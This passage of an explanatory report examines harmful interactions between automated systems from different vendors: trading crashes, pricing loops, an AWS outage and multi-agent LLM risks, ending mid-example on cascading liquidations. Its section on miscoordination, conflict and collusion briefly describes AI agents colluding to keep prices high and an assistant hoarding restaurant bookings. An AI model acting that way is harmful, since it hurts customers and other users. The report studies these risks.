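# When automated systems from different companies interact badly: trading crashes, pricing loops, robotaxi standoffs and AI agents

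## What it means for separately built systems to fail by interacting

Software now trades shares, resets prices in online shops and drives taxis, making many of the decisions that brokers, shopkeepers and drivers used to make. The newest of these systems are LLM agents, software in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, plans and takes actions through tools, repeatedly and with limited human input. Each system has a vendor, the company that builds or operates it, and vendors test their own products, often with great care. But these products interact on exchanges, in marketplaces and at junctions, where no single vendor has designed the whole system.

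An interaction failure is a harmful outcome that two or more automated systems produce by reacting to each other, even though each works roughly as its builder intended. Safety engineers have had a version of this idea for some time. The *STPA Primer*, an introduction to a method for finding hazards in advance, distinguishes accidents caused by component failures from those caused by design flaws or unsafe interactions. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that most safety-engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old, and argues that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete for tightly coupled systems full of computers.

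Computer scientists tend to call this kind of failure "emergent". Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, uses the word for behaviour that nobody can easily predict from the components, and Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define it in much the same way for AI. That definition is too broad here, since emergent behaviour can be harmless and can come from the parts of a single product. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) state the practical worry in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

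### A test for particular cases

People reach for "the algorithms fought each other" rather quickly when something automated goes wrong. Three questions help to decide whether they did:

1. Were there at least two independently designed systems?
2. Did each respond to the other's actions?
3. Would the harm have been absent had either run alone?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the case is an interaction failure between vendors. If only the first answer is no, the same mechanism operates inside one company, which greatly affects who can fix it.

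The second question excludes one-way harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a parked van or a trading program losing money on a faulty data feed. The third follows a rule from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey that leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This question is the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun a trading day with one firm missing. The answer usually rests on a simulation or a reconstruction from logs, so it should be trusted less than the answers to the other two.

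Independence comes in degrees, too. Two vendors may write their own software and rent the same language model to run it.

### How one system reaches another

Systems can react to each other without any contact an engineer would call communication. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link. That includes a shared environment, even if neither agent has a model of the other.

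A price is such a channel. Reid and colleagues imagine an insurance or energy market with a few sellers and a large population of buying agents. One seller lowers its price and the buyers all switch to it. The seller responds to the surge in demand by raising its price, so the buyers all move to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. The buyers never exchange messages. The example is hypothetical, but it requires only software that looks for the lowest price.

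On a road, automated cars interact through physical space. Each car's software responds to the position and speed of the cars around it, which is how two robotaxis can block each other.

Failures involving shared resources develop more slowly. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of paid calls to an online service. Each agent does best on its own task by calling freely, so together they use up the allowance long before it resets, and every agent stalls, including those that made few calls.

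Messages are the most obvious channel. Even a structured message can mislead if the sender's software and the receiver's interpret a field such as "deadline" differently. Agents can also get stuck in conversational loops that derail the task. A company that audits only the messages its software sends and receives will miss the other three channels.

### Feedback gain

In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as part of its input. Whether the loop is dangerous depends largely on its feedback gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. The disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

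Suppose two trading programs from different vendors, A and B, both sell when the price falls. For simplicity, assume neither reacts to falls caused by its own selling. For every cent the price falls, A sells enough to push it down another 1.5 cents. B's selling pushes it down 0.4 cents for every cent of A's push. An outsider's sale then lowers the price by 10 cents, and A reacts first. A's selling lowers the price by another 15 cents, B's response lowers it by 6 more, and A reacts to those 6 cents as a new fall.

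One trip turns 10 cents into 6, so the gain is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The next two trips bring 3.6 cents and then 2.16, and after five trips less than a cent is left. The price eventually settles 62.5 cents lower, about six times the original shock.

Then B's vendor ships an update, and B now adds 0.8 cents for every cent of A's push. The gain becomes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The 10-cent fall comes back as 12 cents, then 14.4, then 17.3. After five trips the returning fall is about 25 cents, and after twenty it is $3.83. Only something outside the loop, such as a rule, a human or an empty account, will end it.

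A's vendor changed nothing, so every test it ran on A alone would still give the same result. The gain depends on both systems, so neither vendor can determine it from its own code alone.

The example assumes a constant gain for simplicity. In practice, programs' responses vary with the size of the fall, and other buyers step in. Speed also matters. Twenty trips around the loop take twenty days if each takes a day, which leaves people time to intervene, but only two seconds if each takes a tenth of a second.

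### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The simplest real case has only one owner. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, runs a database service called DynamoDB. A program that wants to reach it first looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory, which turns names into numerical addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two kinds of software keep those directory entries current. A "Planner" periodically writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. An "Enactor" puts the plan into effect. For resilience, three copies of the Enactor run independently in three separate zones, and late on 19 October 2025 two of them raced:

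1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which it was. It then ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of these and applied it quickly everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same time the first Enactor, relying on a check that was by now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address for the region.
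4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one. Every address for that entry vanished, and the inconsistent state that remained stopped all the Enactors from applying any later plan.

The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to. The failure began at 11:48 PM Pacific time. They had traced it to the directory entries by 12:38 AM and restored all the entries by 2:25 AM.

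The answer to the first question is no, because the Enactors were copies of one program with one owner. The answer to the second is yes, but only in a weak sense. Each Enactor acted on records that the other was changing, and neither rechecked them at the crucial moment. The answer to the third is more clearly yes. A lone Enactor, however slow, would have had no other Enactor to overtake it and then, during clean-up, delete the plan it had just applied.

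The failure involved a bug that AWS calls a "latent race condition", in which a program checks first and acts much later, a mistake programmers know well. The bug did harm only because a second copy of the Enactor was running, so a test of one Enactor by itself would probably have passed.

The other failures that night were of a different kind. Services for launching servers, running code, handling customer calls and signing in to AWS all went wrong because they depended, directly or indirectly, on DynamoDB. This is a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once because they share one design, supplier or service. You can usually tell the two kinds apart with the third question. Even without all the other services, the call-handling service would still have lost its database.

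LLM agents are heavily exposed to this second kind of failure. A company can start thousands of agents from one specification, and Reid and colleagues note that a single flaw then repeats in all of them. Buying from different vendors may help less than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

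The two kinds can also combine, as they did later the same night, when a shared dependency created a backlog and a feedback loop prolonged it. Each of Amazon's physical servers needs a time-limited registration, or lease, with a managing program before it can accept new work. Many leases lapsed while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the managing program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. They held back incoming work, restarted some of the managing machines and had all the leases in place by 5:28 AM, three hours after the original fault had ended.

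### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Variety is the obvious defence against common-mode failure, but it can cause failures of its own. Hammond and colleagues ran a small simulation in which two AI drivers had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One model described pictures of the scene in words, and two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, chose what to do. Without further training, 2 of 40 runs failed. After the researchers trained one copy to pull over to the right, as in the US, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India, 31 of 40 runs failed.

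The researchers trained the drivers to have conflicting conventions, so the size of the gap is very weak evidence about real roads. The mechanism still seems sound. Each driver would have done fine among others that shared its conventions, and the identical copies did better partly because their conventions didn't conflict.

Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, the first of three kinds of failure. They distinguish the three by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, the agents have the same or nearly the same goal but still choose incompatible actions. Two cars on the same road have nearly the same goal, because both lose far more from a crash than either could gain by pushing ahead.

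Conflict here means that agents with different but overlapping goals reach one outcome when another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. This is broader than the ordinary meaning, so a depleted fishery counts as well as a war. An everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone has one, the booking system stops working for all of them.

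Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when sellers who ought to compete keep prices high at their customers' expense. Software can collude without being told to, if it learns that competing hard isn't profitable.

The distinction matters because improvements in AI may affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing the interests that led to them.

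The scheme is less useful for explaining mechanisms. The paper places the American stock-market crash of 2010 in none of the three categories, and treats it instead as a case of network effects and destabilising dynamics. Incentives explain why systems work against each other or together, but not how strongly a feedback loop amplifies their actions. A selling spiral can develop without conflict or collusion.

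### Who is able to step in

After the outage, Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. No company can switch off a competitor's software that way. Reid and colleagues organise their 2026 framework around this limit, and sort LLM agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Singular governance means that one organisation runs every agent, as with a firm's internal help desk or its coding assistants. These systems can still fail badly, but the owner can inspect, change or stop any part.

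In federated governance, several organisations operate under shared rules, which they negotiate themselves or a platform imposes. Examples include pricing agents on an online marketplace and automated bidders in an electricity market. Each organisation controls its own agents, while the shared framework governs how those agents interact, for instance through common message formats, joint tests or automatic pauses. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries work within one international framework.

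Open environments have no central authority. An agent may be unable to determine who owns the agent it is dealing with, what that owner wants, or whether the other party is an AI. Shared rules exist only where participants adopt them voluntarily. The advice for this tier, which is bleak but probably right, is to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first.

The tiers fit older systems reasonably well. A stock exchange with binding rules for its members is federated. Public roads are harder to classify, because traffic law binds every car but does not require rival vendors to share logs or test together.

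Reid and colleagues treat moving from one tier to the next as the deploying organisation's choice, but their own warning about customer service suggests that the organisation sometimes has little choice. Few of the companies they consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents to one another, but consumers' agents had begun to appear as "users" of services that companies had built for people. Such a company has changed nothing in its own system, yet that system now interacts with software that the company did not build, has never tested and cannot switch off.

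## How automated selling fed on itself in the Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news could explain either move. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that someone who checked only the opening and closing prices would not have known that hundreds of billions of dollars had been lost and recovered.

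The programs trading that afternoon belonged to many competing firms. Regulators, the exchange and several groups of economists have since examined the records, and agree much more on the sequence of events than on the cause.

### Who was buying and selling

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Someone who wants to sell immediately takes the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on, so a large sale lowers the price as it uses up the offers. Liquidity, the amount people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, depends on how many offers are near the current price.

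Many of those offers come from market makers, which buy from people in a hurry to sell and sell at a slightly higher price to people in a hurry to buy. Market makers try to hold very little in between, because the price could move against them. By 2010, high-frequency traders did much of this business. These are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold small positions.

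The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose payout depends on the later level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that day. It traded only on CME Group's electronic platform in Chicago, and no rule required anyone to keep offering to buy it. A fund that owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis, so that if prices drop, it gains on the contracts roughly what it loses on the shares.

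Shares, by contrast, trade on about a dozen exchanges, as does SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. SPY and the E-mini follow the same index, so their prices should move together. Arbitrageurs keep them together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, and this trading also spreads a fall in one market to the other within moments.

### From the first sale to the recovery

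The standard account is a joint report published nearly five months later by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote it at length in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*. All times here are Eastern.

Violence over the Greek debt crisis had broken out in Athens the day before the crash. By mid-afternoon on the day of the crash, prices were already swinging widely and offers to buy were getting scarce.

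At 2:32 a mutual-fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The regulators did not name the seller, but Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies it as Waddell & Reed, an investment firm in Kansas. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". This was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

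For several minutes the market absorbed the selling, as high-frequency traders, other market makers and longer-term buyers bought the contracts. Arbitrageurs bought them too and sold SPY or individual shares at the same time, which passed the selling on to the share market. But volume was rising, and the program responded by sending more sell orders, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explained. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the exchange's own analysis, counts about 74,000 E-minis traded in the five minutes from 2:30, 162,000 in the next five and 248,000 in the five after that.

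Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell about 3%, and arbitrage took SPY down by the same amount. By then the high-frequency traders were selling too. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The same contracts were passing repeatedly among firms that did not want to keep them. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* in the trade publication FOW.

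Meanwhile, by 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of what it had held that morning.

At that moment the exchange's computer stopped all E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when stop orders would move the E-mini more than 6 index points, a little over half a percent. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price drops to a set level. These orders can form a feedback loop on their own, since each sale may lower the price enough to trigger the next. People can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

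When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 as the price recovered.

The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares were still falling. The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, which suspended normal trading in a share that moved too fast. It did this for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, but orders could go to other exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers, and the price kept falling until 2:47:15. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent by 2:47:54. At one point Apple traded at almost $100,000. Prices like these came from stub quotes, which are placeholder offers to buy or sell at absurd prices that nobody expects to use. They become the best offers available when all the real ones have gone.

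Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many began as stop orders from ordinary customers. By 3:08 most prices had returned to sensible levels, and the regulators later adopted price bands to keep individual shares from trading at such extreme prices.

CME Group blamed this second collapse on differences between exchanges' rules for handling a sudden fall. It had an interest in blaming the share markets, but the explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the safeguards themselves interacted badly. New York's rule worked as intended, and presumably so did the software that sent orders elsewhere when New York slowed down. Together they may have moved sell orders to the exchanges least able to absorb them. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) offers some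 support, because its measures of how widely trading was scattered across exchanges help explain which securities had the most extreme prices.

### An illustration of the volume loop

The fund's program measured trading volume to judge how much it could sell without disturbing the market. But that volume included the program's own sales and every later resale of those contracts by middlemen. Its selling therefore made the market look busier, which led it to sell more.

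The following numbers are invented to show how this works. Let S be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, V the total volume in that minute, and U the volume that has nothing to do with the program. Let m be the volume that each sold contract generates as traders pass it on, counting the first sale. Then:

S = 0.09 × (V in the previous minute)

V = U + m × S

Putting the first equation into the second gives V = U + 0.09m × (V in the previous minute). The feedback gain is therefore 0.09m. If it is below 1, volume settles at the level where one minute's V equals the next:

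V = U / (1 − 0.09m)

Suppose U is 20,000 contracts a minute and the market is trading at that rate when the program starts. In the first minute the program sells 1,800. If each contract changes hands five times, those sales add 9,000 to the volume. Volume reaches 29,000, so the program sells 2,610 in the next minute. Each further increase in volume is smaller, and volume levels off at about 36,400. If each contract changes hands ten times, the program sells 3,420 in the second minute and 4,878 in the third, and volume rises toward 200,000.

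| Volume per contract sold (m) | Feedback gain | Volume settles at | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.1U | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.8U | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10U | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 1.08 | never settles | 8 minutes |

When m is 10, the program runs out of contracts to sell long before volume reaches its final level. It still finishes in about a quarter of the time it would take if buyers kept what they bought.

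Whoever set the 9% could not control m, which depended on how other firms' programs traded contracts with one another. A test against recorded volume from an earlier day would not have shown the loop, because recorded volume doesn't respond to new sales.

The size of m is hard to estimate. E-mini volume rose from about 15,000 contracts a minute just after 2:30 to about 55,000 a minute just after 2:45. If the loop alone caused that rise, and volume had settled by then, m would have been about 8. But people also trade more when they are frightened, and volume over the whole day was more than double the average of the previous three days, so the loop can account for only part of the increase.

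The equations also leave out the price. Selling 5,000 contracts a minute does little harm if other people want to buy and keep that many. Whether a faster program causes a crash depends on how much buyers are willing to hold.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues, several of whom had worked for the CFTC, measured this using records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days.

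The researchers first identified middlemen by how accounts traded on the three days before the crash, so that nothing an account did during the crash could affect its label. A middleman had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days. On average, it also had to finish the day with a net position no larger than 5% of the volume it had traded, and its holdings could not stray far from that position during the day. The researchers labelled the 16 busiest middlemen high-frequency traders and the rest, a little under 200, market makers.

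The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, on 6 May or any of the earlier days, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. The high-frequency traders' holdings peaked at about 4,000, or 250 per account. Firms that hold so little have to resell most of what they buy, so the same contract can change hands many times, adding to trading volume each time.

Someone else therefore had to keep the contracts. From 2:32 until the pause, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Most of the difference went to traders who fitted neither group, many of them probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the same minutes, so without it, long-term buying and selling would have nearly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same way.

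The researchers then looked at how each group's holdings moved with the price from one second to the next. On the ordinary days, when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible change, high-frequency traders added about 32 contracts in the same second and traditional market makers cut their holdings by about 14. The high-frequency traders were therefore trading in the same direction as the price, while the market makers traded against it.

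Speed seems to be part of the reason. High-frequency traders often took the last few contracts available at a price just before it changed. They normally did about 34% of the buying that accepted a standing offer to sell. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before a price rise and only 15% in the first 100 afterwards.

The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but there was no detectable change in the high-frequency traders' pattern. The fall lasted only 13 minutes and the estimates for it are imprecise, so a 40% rise or fall in the high-frequency traders' same-second response would still fit the data.

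The hot-potato trading looks less like panic when compared with these firms' ordinary days. They traded 27,000 contracts to gain a net 200, but on ordinary days they also finished with almost none, while accounting for a third of volume. Their share of volume was lower on 6 May, at 29%. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported at the time that some people in the industry also doubted this part of the regulators' account.

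High-frequency traders can make a price decline worse even when they trade as they usually do. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier in the decline, and the price dropped further as they sold. They normally sold when the price was falling and their holdings were high, but on most days other traders would have been there to buy.

The study has a large gap because its records contain only completed trades and can't show who withdrew offers to buy, or when. Kirilenko and colleagues also avoid claiming that the high-frequency traders caused the fall, since prices and holdings affect each other.

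Still, their results help to show whether this was an interaction failure. The high-frequency traders followed much the same pattern on 3, 4 and 5 May without a crash. According to Nautilus, Waddell & Reed had also made similar trades for decades without causing one. This is decent evidence that the crash required both the high-frequency trading and Waddell & Reed's selling. However, 6 May was also an unusually nervous day, and nobody can separate the effect of that nervousness from that of the programs.

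### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff blamed a combination of a strained market, a very large order and a program that executed it badly. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The staff's account fits the timing well and explains why the selling sped up, but it explains less well why this order did so much harm when the same firm's earlier ones hadn't.

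CME Group (2010) objected on the day the report came out. It called the order a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day. The program had sent its orders in small pieces, and other traders could not see the total. The fund made more than half of its sales while the price was rising, and it accounted for less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

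The order's 1.3% share of the day's volume greatly understates how hard it was for the market to absorb. Volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so a market can trade millions of contracts in a day even if no one wants to keep 75,000 of them. It is more useful to compare the order with the number of contracts the middlemen were willing to hold, which it exceeded by a factor of more than twelve.

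The 5% is harder to dismiss, though the program's design partly explains it. In the 15 seconds before the pause, the whole market traded about 55,000 contracts, more than it had averaged per minute over the previous five minutes. A program that sets its pace by the previous minute's volume falls behind in such a burst, so its share of sales drops. But this also means the final plunge came mostly from other traders' reactions. Each cycle of the volume loop took about a minute, which was far too slow to drive a collapse that took seconds.

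The program's selling may also have been less reckless than regulators described. Kirilenko and colleagues cite evidence that half of its orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price and wait for a buyer.

That evidence comes from another paper called *The flash crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), who had the fund's trading records. They emphasize arbitrage. Normally, someone who sells E-minis can also reach buyers in the share market, because arbitrageurs buy the E-minis and sell SPY. If that link breaks, the seller has only the buyers in the E-mini market, and the price has to fall much further to attract enough of them.

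In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that prices for the same shares stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. When the gap was widest, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY, but nobody was taking the easy profit. Menkveld and Yueshen see the fund as a victim of the crash as well as a possible cause, because they estimate that all this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value.

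Broken arbitrage would explain why the fall was so deep for an order of this size, but not what broke the arbitrage, and Yueshen writes that the true cause of the crash is still unknown. The explanation is also in some tension with other evidence. The regulators found arbitrageurs still buying futures and selling shares between 2:41 and 2:44, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that likely arbitrageurs took on large holdings during the fall. Perhaps arbitrage weakened before it failed. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

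The recovery also has rival explanations. Prices turned just as the five-second pause ended, and CME Group credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues found that, around the start of the crash, reports of SPY trades began reaching the public data feed later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required those trades to be labelled as late, and the recovery began straight afterwards. Trading programs may have pulled out because the prices they saw no longer made sense, then returned once the labels explained why. Or the delay may have been only a result of the fast trading. The researchers call their idea "preliminary and tenuous", which seems right, but it is still a reason not to treat one well-timed recovery as proof that a five-second pause can stop a crash.

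In April 2015, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, was arrested. The US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. According to The National's *British flash crash trader sentenced to home incarceration for one year*, Sarao had designed a program that placed huge sell orders and quickly withdrew them. The authorities alleged that these orders made the market look full of sellers and helped cause the crash. If so, this was also a case of programs reacting to each other, but one was designed to give the others false information.

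Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, Reuters (2020) reported. The original 22 charges had carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention on top of four months already served. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because of his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). The plea establishes that Sarao spoofed the market but leaves open whether the spoofing caused the crash.

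Aldrich and colleagues think it very unlikely that spoofing caused the crash. They examined the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond and found a heavy surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, consistent with spoofing. But those orders were far from the current price, and on other days surpluses that deep in the book had almost no connection with where the price went next. The spoofing also went on for about five years, so it can't by itself explain why the market collapsed that afternoon.

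They do not rule it out. Some firms' programs might have been monitoring for exactly that kind of surplus, and their reaction might have driven ordinary buyers away. Outside researchers cannot check this because they do not have the specifications of the programs that were running that day.

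## Later crashes driven by automatic risk limits and forced liquidations

The fund that sold in 2010 chose to do so, but in several later crashes much of the damage came from automatic rules meant to limit losses. A trading firm's software may offer to trade smaller amounts when prices swing sharply, or stop quoting prices when its data looks unreliable. An exchange's software may sell a customer's holdings once those holdings have lost too much value.

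Such rules protect the firm that uses them, but they can form a loop when many firms use them. When one program withdraws its offers, the next trade moves the price further. Other programs measure the larger move as extra risk and withdraw too. The loop exists only if each withdrawal worsens what the other programs measure. Firms that all withdraw because of the same bad news are not interacting.

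### US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

The US government borrows by selling Treasury bonds. Investors usually quote a bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price. The yield falls when the price rises. At 9:33 a.m. New York time, the yield on the ten-year bond started to drop from 2.02%. It reached 1.86% in a little over six minutes, then climbed back to 1.99% in about five more.

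These are large moves for one of the safest investments in the world. The U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written by staff from five agencies, notes that the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points that day. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, all of which brought major policy news. The main news on 15 October was a slightly weak report on retail sales at 8:30. Going by past reactions, it should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 points, but the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. The sharpest move came more than half an hour after that.

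The staff used order-by-order records to compare the day with 16 others. Principal trading firms and bank-dealers did most of the trading. Principal trading firms use their own money and trade almost entirely by software, and many would count as high-frequency traders. Bank-dealers also serve customers and do more of their trading by hand.

Both groups cut their risk. The trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered smaller amounts, while the banks moved their prices further apart and at times offered almost no bonds for sale. The amount on offer between 9:30 and 9:45 was about a fifth of its average for that time of day. Trading never stopped, and volume rose to six to ten times its usual level.

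Thin offers made the price easy to move, and the staff found that one set of trading-firm programs bought aggressively as it rose. Most of these purchases enlarged positions the programs already held, which suggests that they were not mainly hedging by market makers that had sold too much. Other programs from the same group of firms were selling to them, so the group's overall position hardly changed.

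The staff found no huge order and little activity from stop orders. They did find several oddities:

- Just before the jump, a few firms that barely traded that day cancelled a very large number of orders far from the current price. The flood of messages slowed the exchange's computer. Some trading programs monitor that delay and change their behaviour when it grows, so those firms could have affected programs with which they never traded.
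- Futures traders could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the market. At about 9:39 the rising price brought some large, older sell orders into view, and the price turned. Most of those orders never traded.
- In the first half of the episode, nearly 15% of trading in the ten-year bond on one major platform consisted of firms trading with themselves, probably because one of a firm's programs met another.

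The self-trading fails the first question of the test for an interaction failure, because both programs had the same owner. The episode as a whole passes the first two questions. The case for the third is by elimination. No news, giant order or wave of stop orders explains the round trip, so the most likely explanation is the firms' reactions to one another. The U.S. Treasury report concludes only that the data show no single cause.

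### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar and soon recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, coordinated the official inquiry. According to BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), the hour was a major factor because few people trade sterling during the London night.

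The pound's fall was orderly at first. It dropped from $1.2600 to $1.2494 in eight seconds while £252 million changed hands on one trading platform, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*, which quotes the inquiry at length. Buying and selling prices stayed close together for a few more seconds. Then the offers to buy nearly vanished, and the price began to move in jumps.

The fall itself caused some of the selling. A bank that has sold a customer the right to sell pounds at a fixed price loses money as the pound drops. It can offset the loss by selling pounds itself, but it has to sell more as the price falls further. Stop orders added to the selling.

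CME's futures exchange automatically paused trading in sterling futures as a safeguard, but the pause may have made the crash worse. Pounds trade elsewhere, through banks and electronic platforms, but some firms use the futures price as a guide when they set their own prices. The BIS inquiry concluded that the pause, together with the lack of offers on the main currency platform, encouraged firms that relied on those prices to withdraw. In 2010, by contrast, the same exchange had credited a five-second pause with ending a crash.

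Bank of England staff tested part of this. In *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (2017), Noss, Pedace and colleagues estimated how far the recorded sell orders should have moved the price. The estimate, given in a shorter account by Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), was between 1.03% and 2.87%. The pound's first drop, of 1.8%, fits that range, but the full fall is several times too large. Something besides the selling must therefore have made the price easier to move. The futures pause may have contributed, as may inexperienced night staff with low risk limits, but Noss and colleagues say it is hard to know how much weight each deserves.

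Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined about 30,000 private trades in currency derivatives, contracts whose value depends on an exchange rate. Its *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) reports that dealers' trading fell from a normal £32 million a second to £0.2 million. That comparison exaggerates the retreat, because the normal figure is a whole-day average and the crash came at midnight. The FCA also found a loop in which dealers could no longer hedge easily in derivatives, so pounds became harder to trade, which in turn disrupted derivatives. It estimated that the loop made pounds 12% harder to trade, a modest effect beside a 9% crash in the currency.

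Better evidence for the futures explanation came nine years later, when a data centre in Chicago failed on 28 November 2025 and took CME's currency futures offline. *How resilient are decentralised markets?*, a Swiss National Bank study by Barthe, Frei and Maag (2026), found that banks and smaller platforms kept trading currencies but that costs rose considerably, mainly because futures prices had disappeared. The gap between buying and selling prices for euros and dollars widened eightfold, and nearly thirtyfold at trading firms that are not banks, according to a trade-press report on the study, *CME outage exposed FX market’s futures dependency, says SNB*.

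The outage was a common-mode failure. It was a much bigger disturbance than the 2016 pause, because it lasted about 11 hours and took down a major currency platform. Still, it shows that firms depend on futures prices, as the BIS inquiry supposed. If the inquiry was right about the pause, the fall in sterling was a very clear interaction failure, because the exchange's pause worked as designed, other firms' programs sensibly stopped quoting when they had no reliable price, and together these removed buyers from a falling market. The evidence makes this probable, but nobody has measured how much of the fall it caused.

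### How one forced sale leads to another

The third case involves borrowing. Many cryptocurrency traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader deposits only a fraction of the contract's value, and this deposit is called margin. If a trader deposits $10 to bet $100 that a price will rise, a 10% fall would wipe out the deposit. The exchange therefore runs a liquidation engine, software that closes the bet before the margin is gone, in this case by selling the contract.

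Suppose a coin trades at $100 on two exchanges, X and Y, and arbitrage keeps their prices equal. Three borrowers have each bet on 1,000 coins. X will sell Ana's position if the price falls to $95 and Chen's if it falls to $88. Y will sell Ben's at $92. Each forced sale lowers the price on both exchanges by $4. Bad news then takes the coin to $95:

1. X sells Ana's position, and the price falls to $91.
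2. That is below Ben's threshold, so Y sells Ben's position. The price falls to $87.
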